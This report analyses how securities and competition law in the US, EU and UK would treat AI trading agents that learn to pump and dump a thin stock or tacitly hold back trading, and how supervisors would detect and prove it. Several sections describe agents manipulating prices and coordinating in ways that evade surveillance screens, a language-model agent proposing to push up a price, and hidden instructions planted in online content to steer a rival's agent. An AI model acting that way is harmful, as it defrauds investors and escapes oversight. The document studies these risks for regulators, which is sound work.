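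A firm accused under the signal or price test can defend itself only by proving that it had legitimate reasons for the trades and that they followed an accepted market practice. A national authority must have approved the practice in advance, after considering factors such as its transparency and effect on liquidity. An authority is unlikely to approve buying without news and selling to trend-chasers. Good faith alone is therefore not a defence, and these rules could apply to firm A even if nobody there knew, whereas US law probably could not.

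The authority still has to show that the signal was false or misleading, which is difficult when the orders were real. Every uninformed purchase is misleading in a sense, because other traders cannot tell it from an informed one, but nobody wants to punish a pension fund for making one. The regulation lists indicators that help separate manipulation from ordinary trading, including trades that make up a large share of a day's volume, positions reversed within a short period, and price changes that later reverse. The invented case shows the last two, although two weeks may not count as a short period.

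Authorities can infer the effect of trades without asking the people who saw them. Rosling King describes a case under an older UK test in which a court inferred from numerous orders on one side of the order book that they had given other traders a misleading impression. That inference is easier for orders a trader does not mean to execute than for purchases it makes. With real purchases, an authority may ask what the trades were for, so intent can become evidence even though the law does not require proof of it.

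Criminal law is narrower. A 2014 EU directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally", according to Better Regulation's *Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014). Member states may go further, but a developer who knew nothing of the manipulation is safe from prosecution wherever the law stops at this minimum. In the UK, the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to create a misleading impression of a market, but only if the accused intended to create that impression. For part of the offence, recklessness about whether the impression was false can be enough.

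The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is in force, and its latest consolidated version is dated 5 June 2026 (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014*, 2014). The UK is also introducing a market abuse regime for cryptoassets. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Market Abuse Regime for Cryptoassets (“MARC”)*, this regime is purely civil and does not require intent. It applies to coins admitted to trading on a UK platform, wherever in the world the conduct takes place. The government plans to start the wider cryptoasset regime in October 2027.

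A broad definition of manipulation may not deter it. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that EU law fails to make wrongdoers bear the costs of manipulation by AI. It points out that manipulation is hard to detect because European trading is spread across borders and venues, and that self-learning systems make it harder to decide who was responsible.

### Why each firm's trades may look lawful

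In the earlier estimate for the $10 stock, the two agents and the trend-chasing investors raised the price by the following amounts:

| Buyer | Shares bought | Contribution to the $3 rise |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's agent | 5,000 | $0.50 |
| Firm B's agent | 5,000 | $0.50 |
| Trend-chasing investors | 20,000 | $2.00 |

Firm A can truthfully say that its orders moved the price by 50 cents over two weeks, about as much as ordinary noise moves it in a day. It can also say that it bought real shares at market prices, risked a loss and sold when it had a profit. Firm B can say the same. If A's purchases drew in followers at the same rate, A alone would have caused a rise of $1.50, so most of the damage either firm did came from other people's decisions.

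An authority needs a legal link between the firms to treat their trades as one scheme. Section 9(a)(2) covers people who act "with" others, but two firms whose agents happened to learn matching behaviour did not act together in any ordinary sense. EU law refers to "persons acting in collaboration" in only one of its examples of manipulation, securing a dominant position in an instrument. An authority may therefore have to prove a separate offence by each firm.

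The firms' states of mind may also differ. If A's developer built an agent to exploit trend-chasers, and B's agent merely learned that rises of this kind tend to continue, US law would probably treat A as a manipulator but not B, even though both traded the same number of shares and made similar profits.

### Inferring a firm's intent from its agent's behaviour

Courts often infer purpose from conduct. A human trader who repeatedly bought when there was no news, then sold to the traders who followed, would have trouble convincing a jury it was a coincidence. The same pattern in an AI agent's trades is weaker evidence of purpose, because the agent could have learned it without anyone at the firm wanting it to.

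An investigator could partly establish why the agent bought by running it in a copy of the market without trend-chasers. If it had been buying in order to sell to them, it should stop. That result would fit the statute's words "for the purpose of inducing" very closely. But the statute applies to persons, not programs, and the test would not show the developer's purpose.

The agent's behaviour becomes evidence about the firm once people there have had a chance to see it. A single episode in one stock might go unnoticed. If the agent earned most of its profit this way in fifty stocks, and a manager reviewed its results every day, it would be hard to believe that nobody at the firm knew. A language-model agent's note proposing to push up the price is also evidence about the firm if an employee read it and did nothing, although the note itself does not state the firm's intention.

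How the firm trained the agent is also relevant. Mizuta built a simulated trader with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the strategies that earn most. The trader discovered manipulation, although he had not intended it to. He points out that an agent tested only on historical prices could not discover this, because its trades do not change recorded prices. Firm A's agent must therefore have learned somewhere that its trades could move the market.

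If a trading agent learned to manipulate prices in a simulator that its firm built, with simulated traders who buy when the price rises, manipulation was foreseeable and a court might ask why nobody checked for it. The simulator alone does not show intent, because firms also have good reasons to build such simulators, such as reducing the cost of large orders. But every published experiment in which a profit-seeking agent learns to manipulate makes it harder for a firm to claim that it could not have foreseen the manipulation.

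### Holding back and the need for an agreement

Manipulation law is hard to apply when the agents jointly restrain their trading. Two firms that both limit their buying after good news still push the price towards fundamental value, though not as far as competing firms would. They don't try to induce anyone to trade, and each order correctly signals, though weakly, that the shares are worth more. The EU definition covers "any other behaviour" that secures an artificial price, but a trader normally has no duty to trade more than it wants to.

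That leaves competition law, which depends on how the firms came to hold back. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who alleges parallel behaviour must also allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. A case cannot proceed on parallel behaviour alone if that behaviour fits each firm's independent interest. Two agents following price triggers they learned from market data are behaving in parallel in this way, even though each agent's restraint depends on the other's.

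Intent does not make up for the lack of an agreement. If the developer at firm A hoped that other firms' agents would hold back too, and designed his agent to reward them for it, he still agreed nothing with firm B. Messages between the developers would change the result, as would a vendor who told each firm that its rivals had accepted the same restraint. Brown's complaint about the word "collusion" has merit here, because what Dou and colleagues' abstract calls collusion "without agreement, communication, or intent" is not an offence under section 1.

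Antitrust claims face another obstacle in securities markets. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing*, also in 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that securities law displaces antitrust law where the two clearly conflict. The case concerned how banks sold newly issued shares, and courts have since allowed antitrust claims in other financial markets, such as claims over the rigging of interest-rate benchmarks. A firm accused of tacit restraint in share trading would probably still argue that securities law displaces the antitrust claim because the SEC already supervises the conduct.

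Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices", a looser idea. In the Eturas case, a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, the EU's highest court ruled that an authority can establish a concerted practice by showing that firms knew about a common system, tacitly accepted it and did not publicly distance themselves from it. The firms must then show that they objected or systematically departed from it.

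Suppose a vendor notifies both trading firms that its next update will stop their agents from placing aggressive orders in small stocks, and both install it without comment. European authorities could build a case on that notice, even if the firms never spoke. A US plaintiff might infer an agreement from the same facts, but would need more evidence that each firm wasn't acting on its own.

If the agents reached the same result by learning, the firms had no common system to accept or reject, so Article 101 does not apply, according to the alert. The treaty's ban on abuse of dominance is little help against two small traders. UK authorities can also investigate a market that works badly and impose remedies without finding that any firm broke the law. The FCA can refer financial markets for such an investigation.

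An authority could easily mistake covert contact between firms for learning by their agents. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers who write about competition risks from AI agents, warn that firms could coordinate through hidden instructions in online content that a rival's agent reads. A language-model trader that reads news and web pages could receive such an instruction without its owner knowing. The firm that planted the instruction would have made contact, so an authority could treat that firm very differently from one whose agent only watched prices. Whether the receiving firm took part would depend on what it knew.

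### New rules on shared pricing algorithms

Recent US law on pricing algorithms mostly concerns rivals that use the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed one company's pricing program. The court held that the separate licences did not themselves restrain trade between the hotels. The plaintiffs had already dropped the argument that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

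The US Department of Justice has focused on the data that pricing software uses. Its proposed settlement with RealPage, a company that recommends rents to landlords, would restrict the use of rivals' recent private information. In October 2025, New York passed a law that bars residential landlords from setting rents through software that coordinates them. The law applies even if the landlord acted only with reckless disregard, but it does not apply outside housing.

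California's law, AB 325, is much broader. Since January 2026 it has banned using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices such a program recommends. The term covers methods used by two or more persons that draw on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law also makes it easier to bring a case in state court, because a complaint no longer has to include facts tending to rule out independent action.

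Legislators wrote these rules with rents, hotel rooms and consumer prices in mind. California's law is not limited to particular industries, so it could in principle cover a trading agent that one vendor sells to several firms. But it is unclear whether an order to buy shares sets a "price" in the sense the law intends, or whether a state can regulate trading on a national exchange this way. Two separately built agents that see only public prices are not a common algorithm, so the law would not cover the hypothetical case.

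### Proposals to change the intent requirement

The most concrete US proposal was the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. The bill would have made anyone who deployed an AI system liable for the system's violations of securities law, whatever their state of mind, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. Rauterberg explains that this would in effect replace intent with negligence. Congress had not passed the bill when its term ended in January 2025.

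A rule that did not require intent would cover a developer who saw signs of manipulation and carried on, and might cover one who knew nothing but should have tested more thoroughly. However, intent is the only feature that distinguishes trade-based manipulation from ordinary trading. Without its purpose requirement, section 9(a)(2) would cover any series of trades that moves a price, including a pension fund's purchase of a large holding. A legislature that removes intent therefore has to define the harmful act in some other way.

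Gina-Gail Fletcher, a law professor, has tried to supply such a definition. In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (2018), she argues that real trades should count as manipulation only when they impede a market's efficiency and undermine its integrity. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), she applies a similar idea to algorithms, urging lawmakers to drop the scienter requirement and look at results instead. She also doubts that transparency about how algorithms work would be enough.

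This approach treats the same harm the same way, whether or not anyone planned it. But measuring efficiency requires an estimate of what the stock was worth, and such estimates are unreliable for a small company that few people follow. The test could also be too broad. Dou and colleagues found that joint restraint makes prices less accurate. An informed investor who decides not to trade has the same effect, but few people would call that manipulation.

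Critics of liability for real trades add that it may discourage useful ones. The scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross, whose argument the *Markowski* opinion discusses, said that an enthusiastic investor and a manipulator can behave identically, so a broad rule may frighten off the investor. They also expected most manipulation through real trades to fail when the manipulator sold, but it can be profitable if other traders chase the trend or the manipulator holds a contract tied to the price.

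In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yadav (2016) argues that intent, negligence and strict liability all work badly for automated trading, and so doubts that choosing a different standard of fault would solve the problem. Intent is hard to find in a program that acts by itself. Negligence assumes that courts can identify a reasonable level of care, but careful firms may still make small errors that spread quickly through connected markets. Strict liability could make firms pay for harm they could not have prevented, and might drive useful traders away.

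Her criticism of negligence is weaker where a known test can reveal the behaviour. A firm can check whether its agent keeps buying once the trend-chasers are gone, and a court can ask whether the firm ran that check. The criticism still holds for joint behaviour that appears only when two firms' agents interact, because neither firm can normally test its agent against the other's.

Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer, has proposed a sliding scale. If people supervise an AI system closely and understand how it works, courts would still ask what those people intended. The more freely a firm lets an opaque system act, the less proof of intent or foreseeability a court would require. This would give firm A a reason to supervise its agent, but it could also encourage token supervision, such as having an employee approve thousands of orders a day without reading them. Firms would also struggle to predict where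 a court would place them on the scale.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems (2023)* notes that Bathaee and Scopino both focus on the intent requirement, but cites the objection that removing that requirement is not straightforward, particularly in criminal law. Courts normally imprison people only if they are personally to blame. Civil penalties and orders to return profits raise fewer difficulties, and under European market abuse law a regulator can impose them without proving intent.

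Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl would rely less on deciding fault after the event. Summarizing their earlier work, Azzutti and Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that intent and causation may stop working as legal tests when even an algorithm's developers cannot explain its decisions. In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl add that an authority would have to work out what each person contributed to designing, building, using and maintaining the system.

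Azzutti and colleagues propose duties at each stage of an AI system's life, stricter for riskier systems, combined with after-the-fact enforcement. They object that existing rules treat algorithmic trading as one category, with little regard for how sophisticated a system is. The main drawback of their proposal is that a firm could fulfil every duty and still run an agent that manipulates a stock, leaving the followers with their losses. They also acknowledge that forcing firms to open up their systems could expose trade secrets and discourage innovation.

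### Proposals to change the agreement requirement

Goldstein explains that regulators have looked for communication because they assumed people could hardly sustain collusion without it. His simulations suggest that algorithms can, so he thinks regulators may have to change their approach, though he does not propose a specific rule.

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices, whether or not the firms had made any agreement. Courts look for messages between people because they cannot see a person's strategy, but an algorithm's strategy can in principle be inspected by reading the code or by feeding the program data and watching its response. To identify which programs to ban, researchers would let algorithms learn in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when they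 collude but not when they compete.

The deviation test of Tran and Yu shows how an authority might apply such a ban to trading. Under this test, the ban would cover agents that use price triggers in quiet markets, but not agents that hold back because of over-pruning bias, since those agents don't punish anyone. In a thin, noisy stock, the bias is the more plausible cause of restraint, so the ban might miss the cases that would most concern a supervisor there.

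A ban could also catch harmless programs. An agent that trades more aggressively after a sharp price move may be responding to news. The price wars of Q-learners follow no consistent pattern, so a program might pass one test and fail the next. Firms would need to know before deployment which responses are illegal. Harrington's proposal leaves researchers to identify those responses, and their work has so far used simple simulated markets. This is a reason to develop the test before writing the ban.

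A milder change would be to lower the standard of proof, as California has done for complaints. That would help when firms agreed but hid the evidence, but not when agents learned to coordinate by themselves, because the plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement in the end.

### Results by regime

The table gives the likely results for a joint pump and dump by the two agents, assuming the firms had no contact. If the agents only held back, the manipulation rules would probably not apply in any of the three versions.

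| Regime | Developer wanted it | Developer saw signs and carried on | Nobody knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Probably a breach | Uncertain; knowledge is not purpose | No breach |
| US: Exchange Act, section 10(b) | Probably a breach | Possible if the court accepts recklessness | No breach |
| US: Commodity Exchange Act, price manipulation (futures and swaps) | Breach if the price was artificial and the firm caused it | Unlikely without specific intent | No breach |
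| US: CFTC Rule 180.1 (futures and swaps) | Breach if the trades deceived others | Possible through recklessness | No breach |
| US: Sherman Act, section 1 | No breach without an agreement | No breach | No breach |
| California: AB 325 | No breach; the agents are not a common algorithm | No breach | No breach |
| EU and UK: civil market abuse rules | Breach if the signal was misleading or the price artificial | Same test | Same test, so a breach is possible |
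| EU: criminal law under the 2014 directive | Probably a crime in serious cases | Depends on national law | Not a crime under the directive's minimum |
| UK: Financial Services Act 2012 | Probably a crime | Unlikely unless he intended the misleading impression | Not a crime |
| EU and UK: competition law | No breach without a concerted practice | No breach | No breach |

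## From trading records to subpoenas and charges

The two firms face legal trouble only if an authority notices their trading and can prove why it happened. An investigation usually starts with a surveillance alert. Staff then find out who owns the accounts, demand records from the firms and analyse them, and lawyers decide whether to bring a case. Authorities developed these steps for human traders, who tend to leave some evidence of their intent.

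### Surveillance alerts

Exchanges and supervisors run software that searches trading records for known signs of misconduct such as spoofing and wash trading. Two agents that learn to pump a stock together leave no such signs. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that the machines in his simulations "come to behave in a way that is difficult to detect". A screen for such conduct would have to rely on vaguer signs, such as two accounts that both bought before a price rise that no news explained and both sold near the top, but plenty of innocent traders also do this.

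Suppose a screen examines 100,000 trading episodes in a year, and agents coordinated in 100 of them. The screen catches 90 per cent of the coordinated episodes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Episodes | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Not coordinated | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 | 97,912 |

Only about 4 per cent of the alerts are real, because innocent episodes outnumber coordinated ones by almost a thousand to one. If an analyst needs two days to check each alert, the supervisor needs about 19 analysts working all year to find the 90 real cases. For half of the alerts to be real, the screen would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 innocent episodes.

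A second screen helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, it would keep 81 of the real alerts and only 40 of the false ones, so two thirds of the remaining alerts would be real. But the features of a thin stock that cause errors in one screen will probably cause errors in the other. If the second screen also flagged 30 per cent of the first one's false alerts, only 12 per cent of the remaining alerts would be real.

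Learning agents are easier to detect in one respect, because they repeat their behavior. An innocent pair of firms that trade together in 50 episodes should set off the screen about once, and only one such pair in 300 would set it off five times or more. A supervisor who counts alerts for each pair of firms can therefore discard most of the false ones. The count is less useful for ruling out herding, since two firms that follow the same signal will also set off the screen repeatedly.

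The accuracy figures in this example are hard to obtain. A supervisor can measure a spoofing screen's accuracy by running it on proven cases of spoofing, but nobody has a proven case of learning agents coordinating in a live market. The supervisor could use simulated episodes instead, though real agents may trade differently. The number of coordinated episodes is also unknown. If there were ten instead of 100, fewer than one alert in 200 would be real.

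Supervisors now use AI to review this material faster. The FCA plans a "market first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale trades, according to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day, so even one wrong flag per million rows would produce a thousand false alerts daily.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) has gone further. Its analysts match stock tips on social media against trading records to find pump-and-dump schemes, Chakraborty and Bhatia report in *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*. In 2026, SEBI took action against a JPMorgan unit six days after its systems flagged suspicious trades in a new closing auction. An AI alert was one of several factors in the case. SEBI has since impounded the alleged gains and lifted a trading ban, and its investigation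 continues.

Six days is very fast, but the speed helps most with conduct that analysts already recognise. Matching posts to trades finds nothing if the agents never post. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that other agencies use AI to monitor exposures and communication, but two agents that exchange no messages would also pass the communication check. The UK competition authority's bid-rigging tool is a better model because it scans public tenders for suspicious patterns across several bidders.

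### Who owns the accounts

Once an alert looks serious, investigators find out who placed the orders, which is fairly easy on a regulated exchange. In the US, a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail records almost every order in stocks and listed options. EU and UK firms must include a code in their transaction reports for any algorithm that made the trading decision. The code shows that a program was responsible, but not who supplied the program or how often the firm retrained it.

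In an ordinary manipulation case, investigators hope to find that apparently separate accounts have one owner. In the $10 stock, they would find two unrelated firms, which would rule out common ownership, the simplest explanation. An investigation of human traders would often stop there, but in this case investigators should also check whether the firms share a vendor, a model or a data feed.

Cryptocurrency wallets pose the opposite problem, because anyone can see the trades but not who owns the wallets. *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation* (2025), a press release from the US Attorney's Office in Massachusetts, describes a firm that spread its trades over multiple accounts to hide them on a public blockchain. An investigator can follow the money to an exchange that checks its customers' identities and ask that exchange for a name.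 If the money never reaches such an exchange, the investigator may not learn whether two wallets belong to rivals or to the same person. If one person owns both, the agents trading from them are a single manipulator, and the question of tacit coordination doesn't arise.

Investigations take longer when the trading crosses borders. Since Brexit, EU authorities have lost automatic access to transaction reports from UK firms and depend on the UK to share suspicious activity reports voluntarily, according to AlixPartners' *How The New Age Of AI Can Guard Global Markets* (2025). More than 120 securities regulators have signed an agreement to exchange trading and ownership records on request, but a regulator has to know what to request. If one agent trades a share in London and the other trades a contract on it in Frankfurt, each supervisor may see only half of the pattern, which may not look suspicious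 on its own.

### What a subpoena can obtain

A US agency can demand records without showing that anyone probably broke the law. The agency needs a proper purpose, and the records must be relevant to that purpose, so even an alert with a 4 per cent chance of being right could lead to a subpoena. A search warrant requires probable cause, which the alert alone would not establish. EU market abuse law gives authorities access to any relevant document or data, in any form.

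For a trading agent, the most useful records are these:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code and reward settings | What the firm told the agent to maximise, and how heavily the agent weighed later profits | A goal of maximum profit fits both a guilty and an innocent developer |
| Training data and simulator | Whether the agent practised against trend-chasers or copies of a rival | Firms have good reasons to simulate both |
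| Saved model versions | How the agent in use on a given day responds to a given market | What the developers wanted it to learn |
| Decision logs | What the agent observed before each order, and how it scored the alternatives | Why it came to score them that way |
| Prompts and agents' notes | The instructions to a language model, and its written plans | Whether the agent acted on its notes |
| Test reports and profit summaries | What employees could have seen before and after deployment | Whether anyone read them |

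There may be no messages between the firms and no written plan at either one for a subpoena to produce. The Q-learner described earlier keeps its strategy in a table of 11,250 numbers, and no employee could have recognised a scheme by reading it. This kind of agent's code contains the rule for learning but not the learned strategy, so an investigator who obtains only the code has very little evidence.

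Firms also resist handing over code. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that certain trading firms keep their source code open to inspection without a subpoena. The industry objected that this would expose its most valuable secrets, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020. In the US, a company can't refuse a subpoena on the ground that its records incriminate it. An individual who runs an agent can refuse if handing over the records would amount to testifying against himself.

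### Models that have changed or belong to someone else

Investigators often arrive months after the trades, and an agent that keeps learning will have changed by then. After 50 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, a table entry keeps only about half a per cent of its old value. A copy seized at that point is almost no evidence of what the agent had learned when it traded.

EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to record every material change to their software, including who made it and who approved it. The rules suit programs that people edit, but a learning agent changes after every trade without anyone making or approving the change. It is unclear which of these changes a firm would have to record.

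Suppose firm A saves its agent every Sunday and the suspicious purchase happened on a Thursday. An expert can reconstruct Thursday's agent by restoring Sunday's copy and repeating each update since, provided the firm kept the market data, profits and random draws for those days. With only the orders, the expert has to guess how the agent had changed. In its first letter, an authority should therefore tell the firm to save a copy of the agent and stop deleting logs, even if it requests nothing else yet.

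Many firms will not have the model because they rent it from a developer. They will have their own prompts and the model's replies, but the developer may retire that version of the model before anyone asks for it. The same request may also produce different answers, as Tran and Yu found with OpenAI's interface, so an expert would have to run the model many times and report how often it buys. If it bought in 140 of 200 runs, the expert could say that it buys about 70 per cent of the time in that situation, give or take six percentage points, but could not say what it would have done on the day.

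Vendors may be more useful witnesses than the firms, because a vendor that supplies both firms knows that their agents share a model, while each firm knows only its own contract. The vendor may also have noticed that its customers' agents were trading alike. A subpoena to the vendor could turn up the kind of notice to customers that would support a competition case in Europe.

### What proof has rested on

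The closest historical parallel to silent coordination is the Nasdaq affair of the 1990s. Dealers then quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, such as $10⅛. Avoiding them kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. When newspapers reported the findings, dealers in several of the largest stocks suddenly began to use odd eighths. Other economists attributed the original pattern to a natural preference for round numbers, but that does not easily explain the sudden change.

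The price pattern started the investigation, and the rest of the evidence came from recordings of traders' telephone calls. The US Department of Justice reviewed thousands of hours of them and found dealers pressuring others who had narrowed their quotes. In July 1996 it sued 24 firms and settled with them the same day. The firms admitted nothing but agreed to record some of their traders' calls. Investors later settled their claims for about $1 billion.

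Two Q-learners that behaved the same way would have left the price pattern but no tapes. They would also have continued after the newspaper stories, because they don't take news as an input.

In *United States v. Coscia*, a program carried out a trading strategy that a person had designed. Michael Coscia's software placed a small order on one side of a futures market and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large orders once the small one had traded. A full cycle in copper futures took about two thirds of a second, according to the appeal court's opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017). Over about ten weeks in 2011, the software placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

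Coscia's trading records were unusually lopsided. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of his small orders traded but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones, according to the National Law Review. He argued that cancelling orders is common and that anyone could have traded against his before he cancelled them. His programmer, Jeremiah Park, made that hard to believe by testifying that he had designed the large orders to avoid trading, and that Coscia had asked for a program that acted "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market. At the appeal hearing, Ripple pointed to Park's testimony as critical to showing intent, Law360 (2017) reported.

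Coscia received a three-year prison sentence. The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction in 2017 and rejected his request for a new trial in *Coscia v. United States* (2021). If a learning agent had discovered the same trick, the cancellation figures might have looked identical, but Park could have told the jury only that Coscia had asked for a program that made money.

The NexFundAI case of 2024 relied even more on what people said. The FBI created a cryptocurrency company and token called NexFundAI, then posed as a client looking for firms to trade the token. *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud* (2024), from the US Attorney's Office in Massachusetts, lists charges against three firms over trading in the token and a fourth, Gotbit, over a similar scheme. On video calls, an employee of one firm, CLS Global, explained that its algorithm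 traded with itself from several wallets so that the trades looked like ordinary activity, and said, "I know that it's wash trading."

CLS Global pleaded guilty, and in April 2025 a court ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from US cryptocurrency markets for three years, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*. The charges against its employee were still unproven at the time of that announcement. In June 2025 the founder of Gotbit received eight months in prison, and his firm forfeited about $23 million and had to close. Liu Zhou, the founder of the third firm, MyTrade, also pleaded guilty. *Crypto Platform Founder Sentenced In Wash-Trading Case* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that a platform founder avoided prison in August 2026, and that founder appears to be Zhou.

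An undercover client would not have exposed the two firms in the $10 stock, since neither had a scheme to sell or describe. An authority could try to provoke the agents with its own trades, but in a thin market those trades would move the price at other investors' expense.

India's case against the trading firm Jane Street comes closest to relying on trading patterns alone. SEBI alleges that on some days when index options expired, the firm bought shares in the Bank Nifty index early in the session and bet against the index with options. It then allegedly sold the shares at a loss but made far more on the options (The Denver Gazette, 2025). The case covers 21 expiry days. From January 2023 to March 2025, the firm made ₹444 billion on index options and lost ₹77 billion on shares and futures, according to SEBI figures in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25*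 (2026). SEBI treats about ₹48 billion ($567 million) of the firm's gains as unlawful. Jane Street denies manipulation and has called the trades ordinary index arbitrage.

Two earlier reviews of the same firm's trading, by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and SEBI's own surveillance department a month later, reportedly found no proof that the firm moved the index to benefit its options. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports that, according to Jane Street's lawyer, the exchange's review covered 16 of the 27 months in SEBI's later order. Outlook Business' *Sebi vs Jane Street* reports that the exchange had looked only at a handful of stocks in the first hour of trading, and that a later minute-by-minute review raised concerns. A pattern can therefore appear or disappear depending on which hours and stocks analysts include, so it is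 risky to use as the only evidence, especially if they choose the window after seeing the results.

SEBI has not proved its case. It barred Jane Street by an interim order in July 2025, without hearing the firm first, and lifted the bar after the firm deposited the alleged gains. Since then, the dispute has been about documents. In October 2026 an appeals tribunal finished hearing arguments on Jane Street's demand for more of the regulator's data and reserved its order until 21 October, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*.

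Jane Street bought shares and sold them at a loss, which also raises the question of what else it stood to gain. The options are a possible answer. The two agents trading the $10 stock simply bought low and sold high, so their trades lacked this clue. In the Nasdaq, Coscia and NexFundAI cases, the proof came from combining a suspicious trading pattern with somebody's words, but the agents' developers may have no such evidence to give.

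### What machine records can add

Learning agents can be easier to investigate than human traders in some respects. A human trader's reasons are mostly in his head, and he can misremember them or lie. When CFTC lawyers asked Coscia why his program cancelled only the large orders when they were about to trade, he said that was just how it was programmed. If an agent has full logs, investigators can see everything it observed before each order and every alternative it considered.

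Investigators can also rerun an agent, which they cannot do with a human trader. They can put firm A's agent back into the second week of the price rise a thousand times, with and without trend-chasers, and apply a deviation test to both firms' agents. Prosecutors in the Nasdaq affair had to infer from recorded calls how dealers would treat a colleague who stopped cooperating. An expert with working copies of the agents could measure how each one responds when the other deviates.

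This evidence would show what happened better than it would show who is to blame. E-mail, test reports and testimony are still the best evidence on the people at the firm. A rerun's result also depends on how the market is simulated. If the prosecution's expert assumes that trend-chasers buy three shares for every two the agent buys, the defence will hire an expert who assumes they buy only one. In a thinly traded stock with little data, both assumptions may be defensible.

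The dispute over Jane Street's documents suggests another problem. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the firm wants order logs with its counterparties' details, which SEBI calls irrelevant because it alleges no collusion with them. A regulator couldn't give that answer in a case about two agents that respond to each other. Firm A could reasonably say that it can't test the accusation without firm B's agent, while B would object to giving a rival its most valuable program. A court could let a neutral expert run both agents and report the results to each side. That would protect both firms' secrets, but A's lawyers would find it harder to challenge an experiment they couldn't repeat.

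### Charging or settling

After gathering evidence, an authority can bring criminal charges, bring a civil case, settle, or close the file. In the US, prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the SEC and CFTC normally need to show only that their allegations are more likely true than not. Under either standard, the case fails if a required element, such as intent, is missing.

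Most authorities would probably drop the case if it involved only the $10 stock. The agents made about $20,000 between them, and a single expert could cost more than that. The case becomes worth bringing when investigators add up many episodes. If firm A's agent made $10,000 in each of 50 stocks every month, it earned $6 million a year. A larger total also strengthens the evidence that managers knew.

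The evidence may also support a case against only one firm. If A's test reports describe its agent selling into price rises that it had started, and B's do not, an authority can charge A as a manipulator acting alone and call B as a witness. The authority then doesn't have to prove any link between the agents, but B's part in the conduct goes uncharged and its agent may go on trading as before.

Settlement suits these cases better than it suits most others. The firm avoids a trial over a program that it can't fully explain, and the authority avoids an untested question of law. The firm can agree to return the profits and retrain the agent without either side having to decide what anyone intended. But then no court rules on the legal question, so other firms learn little about what is legal. The Nasdaq dealers' settlement at least required them to record calls, which made any repeat of their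 conduct easier to prove. An equivalent term here would require the firm to keep every version of its agent.

### Whether charges deter

Economists usually model deterrence, following Gary Becker's 1968 work, by comparing the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. US prosecutors can seek a fine for market manipulation of up to $5 million, or twice the gain or loss. A $5 million fine would deter a firm that stood to gain $10,000 if the firm thought its chance of paying was above about one in 500. If a court instead took back the profit and fined the firm only twice the gain, the chance would have to exceed one in three.

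Suppose the supervisor can investigate only 200 of the earlier screen's 2,088 alerts, chosen at random, and proves intent in a tenth of the real cases it opens. A coordinated episode would then lead to a penalty less than 1 per cent of the time. At that rate, the largest fines would still deter, but penalties proportional to the profit would not.

Recent sentences have often been closer to the second kind. Gotbit forfeited about $23 million after taking tens of millions from clients. *Crypto 'Wash Trading' Co. Employee Ordered To Self-Deport* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, in a separate wash-trading case in California, a judge sentenced one of ten foreign defendants to time served and ordered him to leave the country. Bringing foreign defendants to court also takes work. CLS Global had more than 50 employees, none of them in the US, and Gotbit's founder spent over four months in Portugal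 between his arrest and his extradition.

All of these defendants knew what they were doing. When no person chose the conduct, prosecutors can't prove intent, so the expected penalty is zero no matter how large the fine is.

A fine doesn't affect the agent either, because legal penalties normally aren't part of its reward. Even if the firm subtracted the fine from the reward, an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.95 would treat a $5 million fine two years from now as a loss of less than a hundredth of a cent today. The agent would also have no way to tell which of its thousands of orders had caused the fine.

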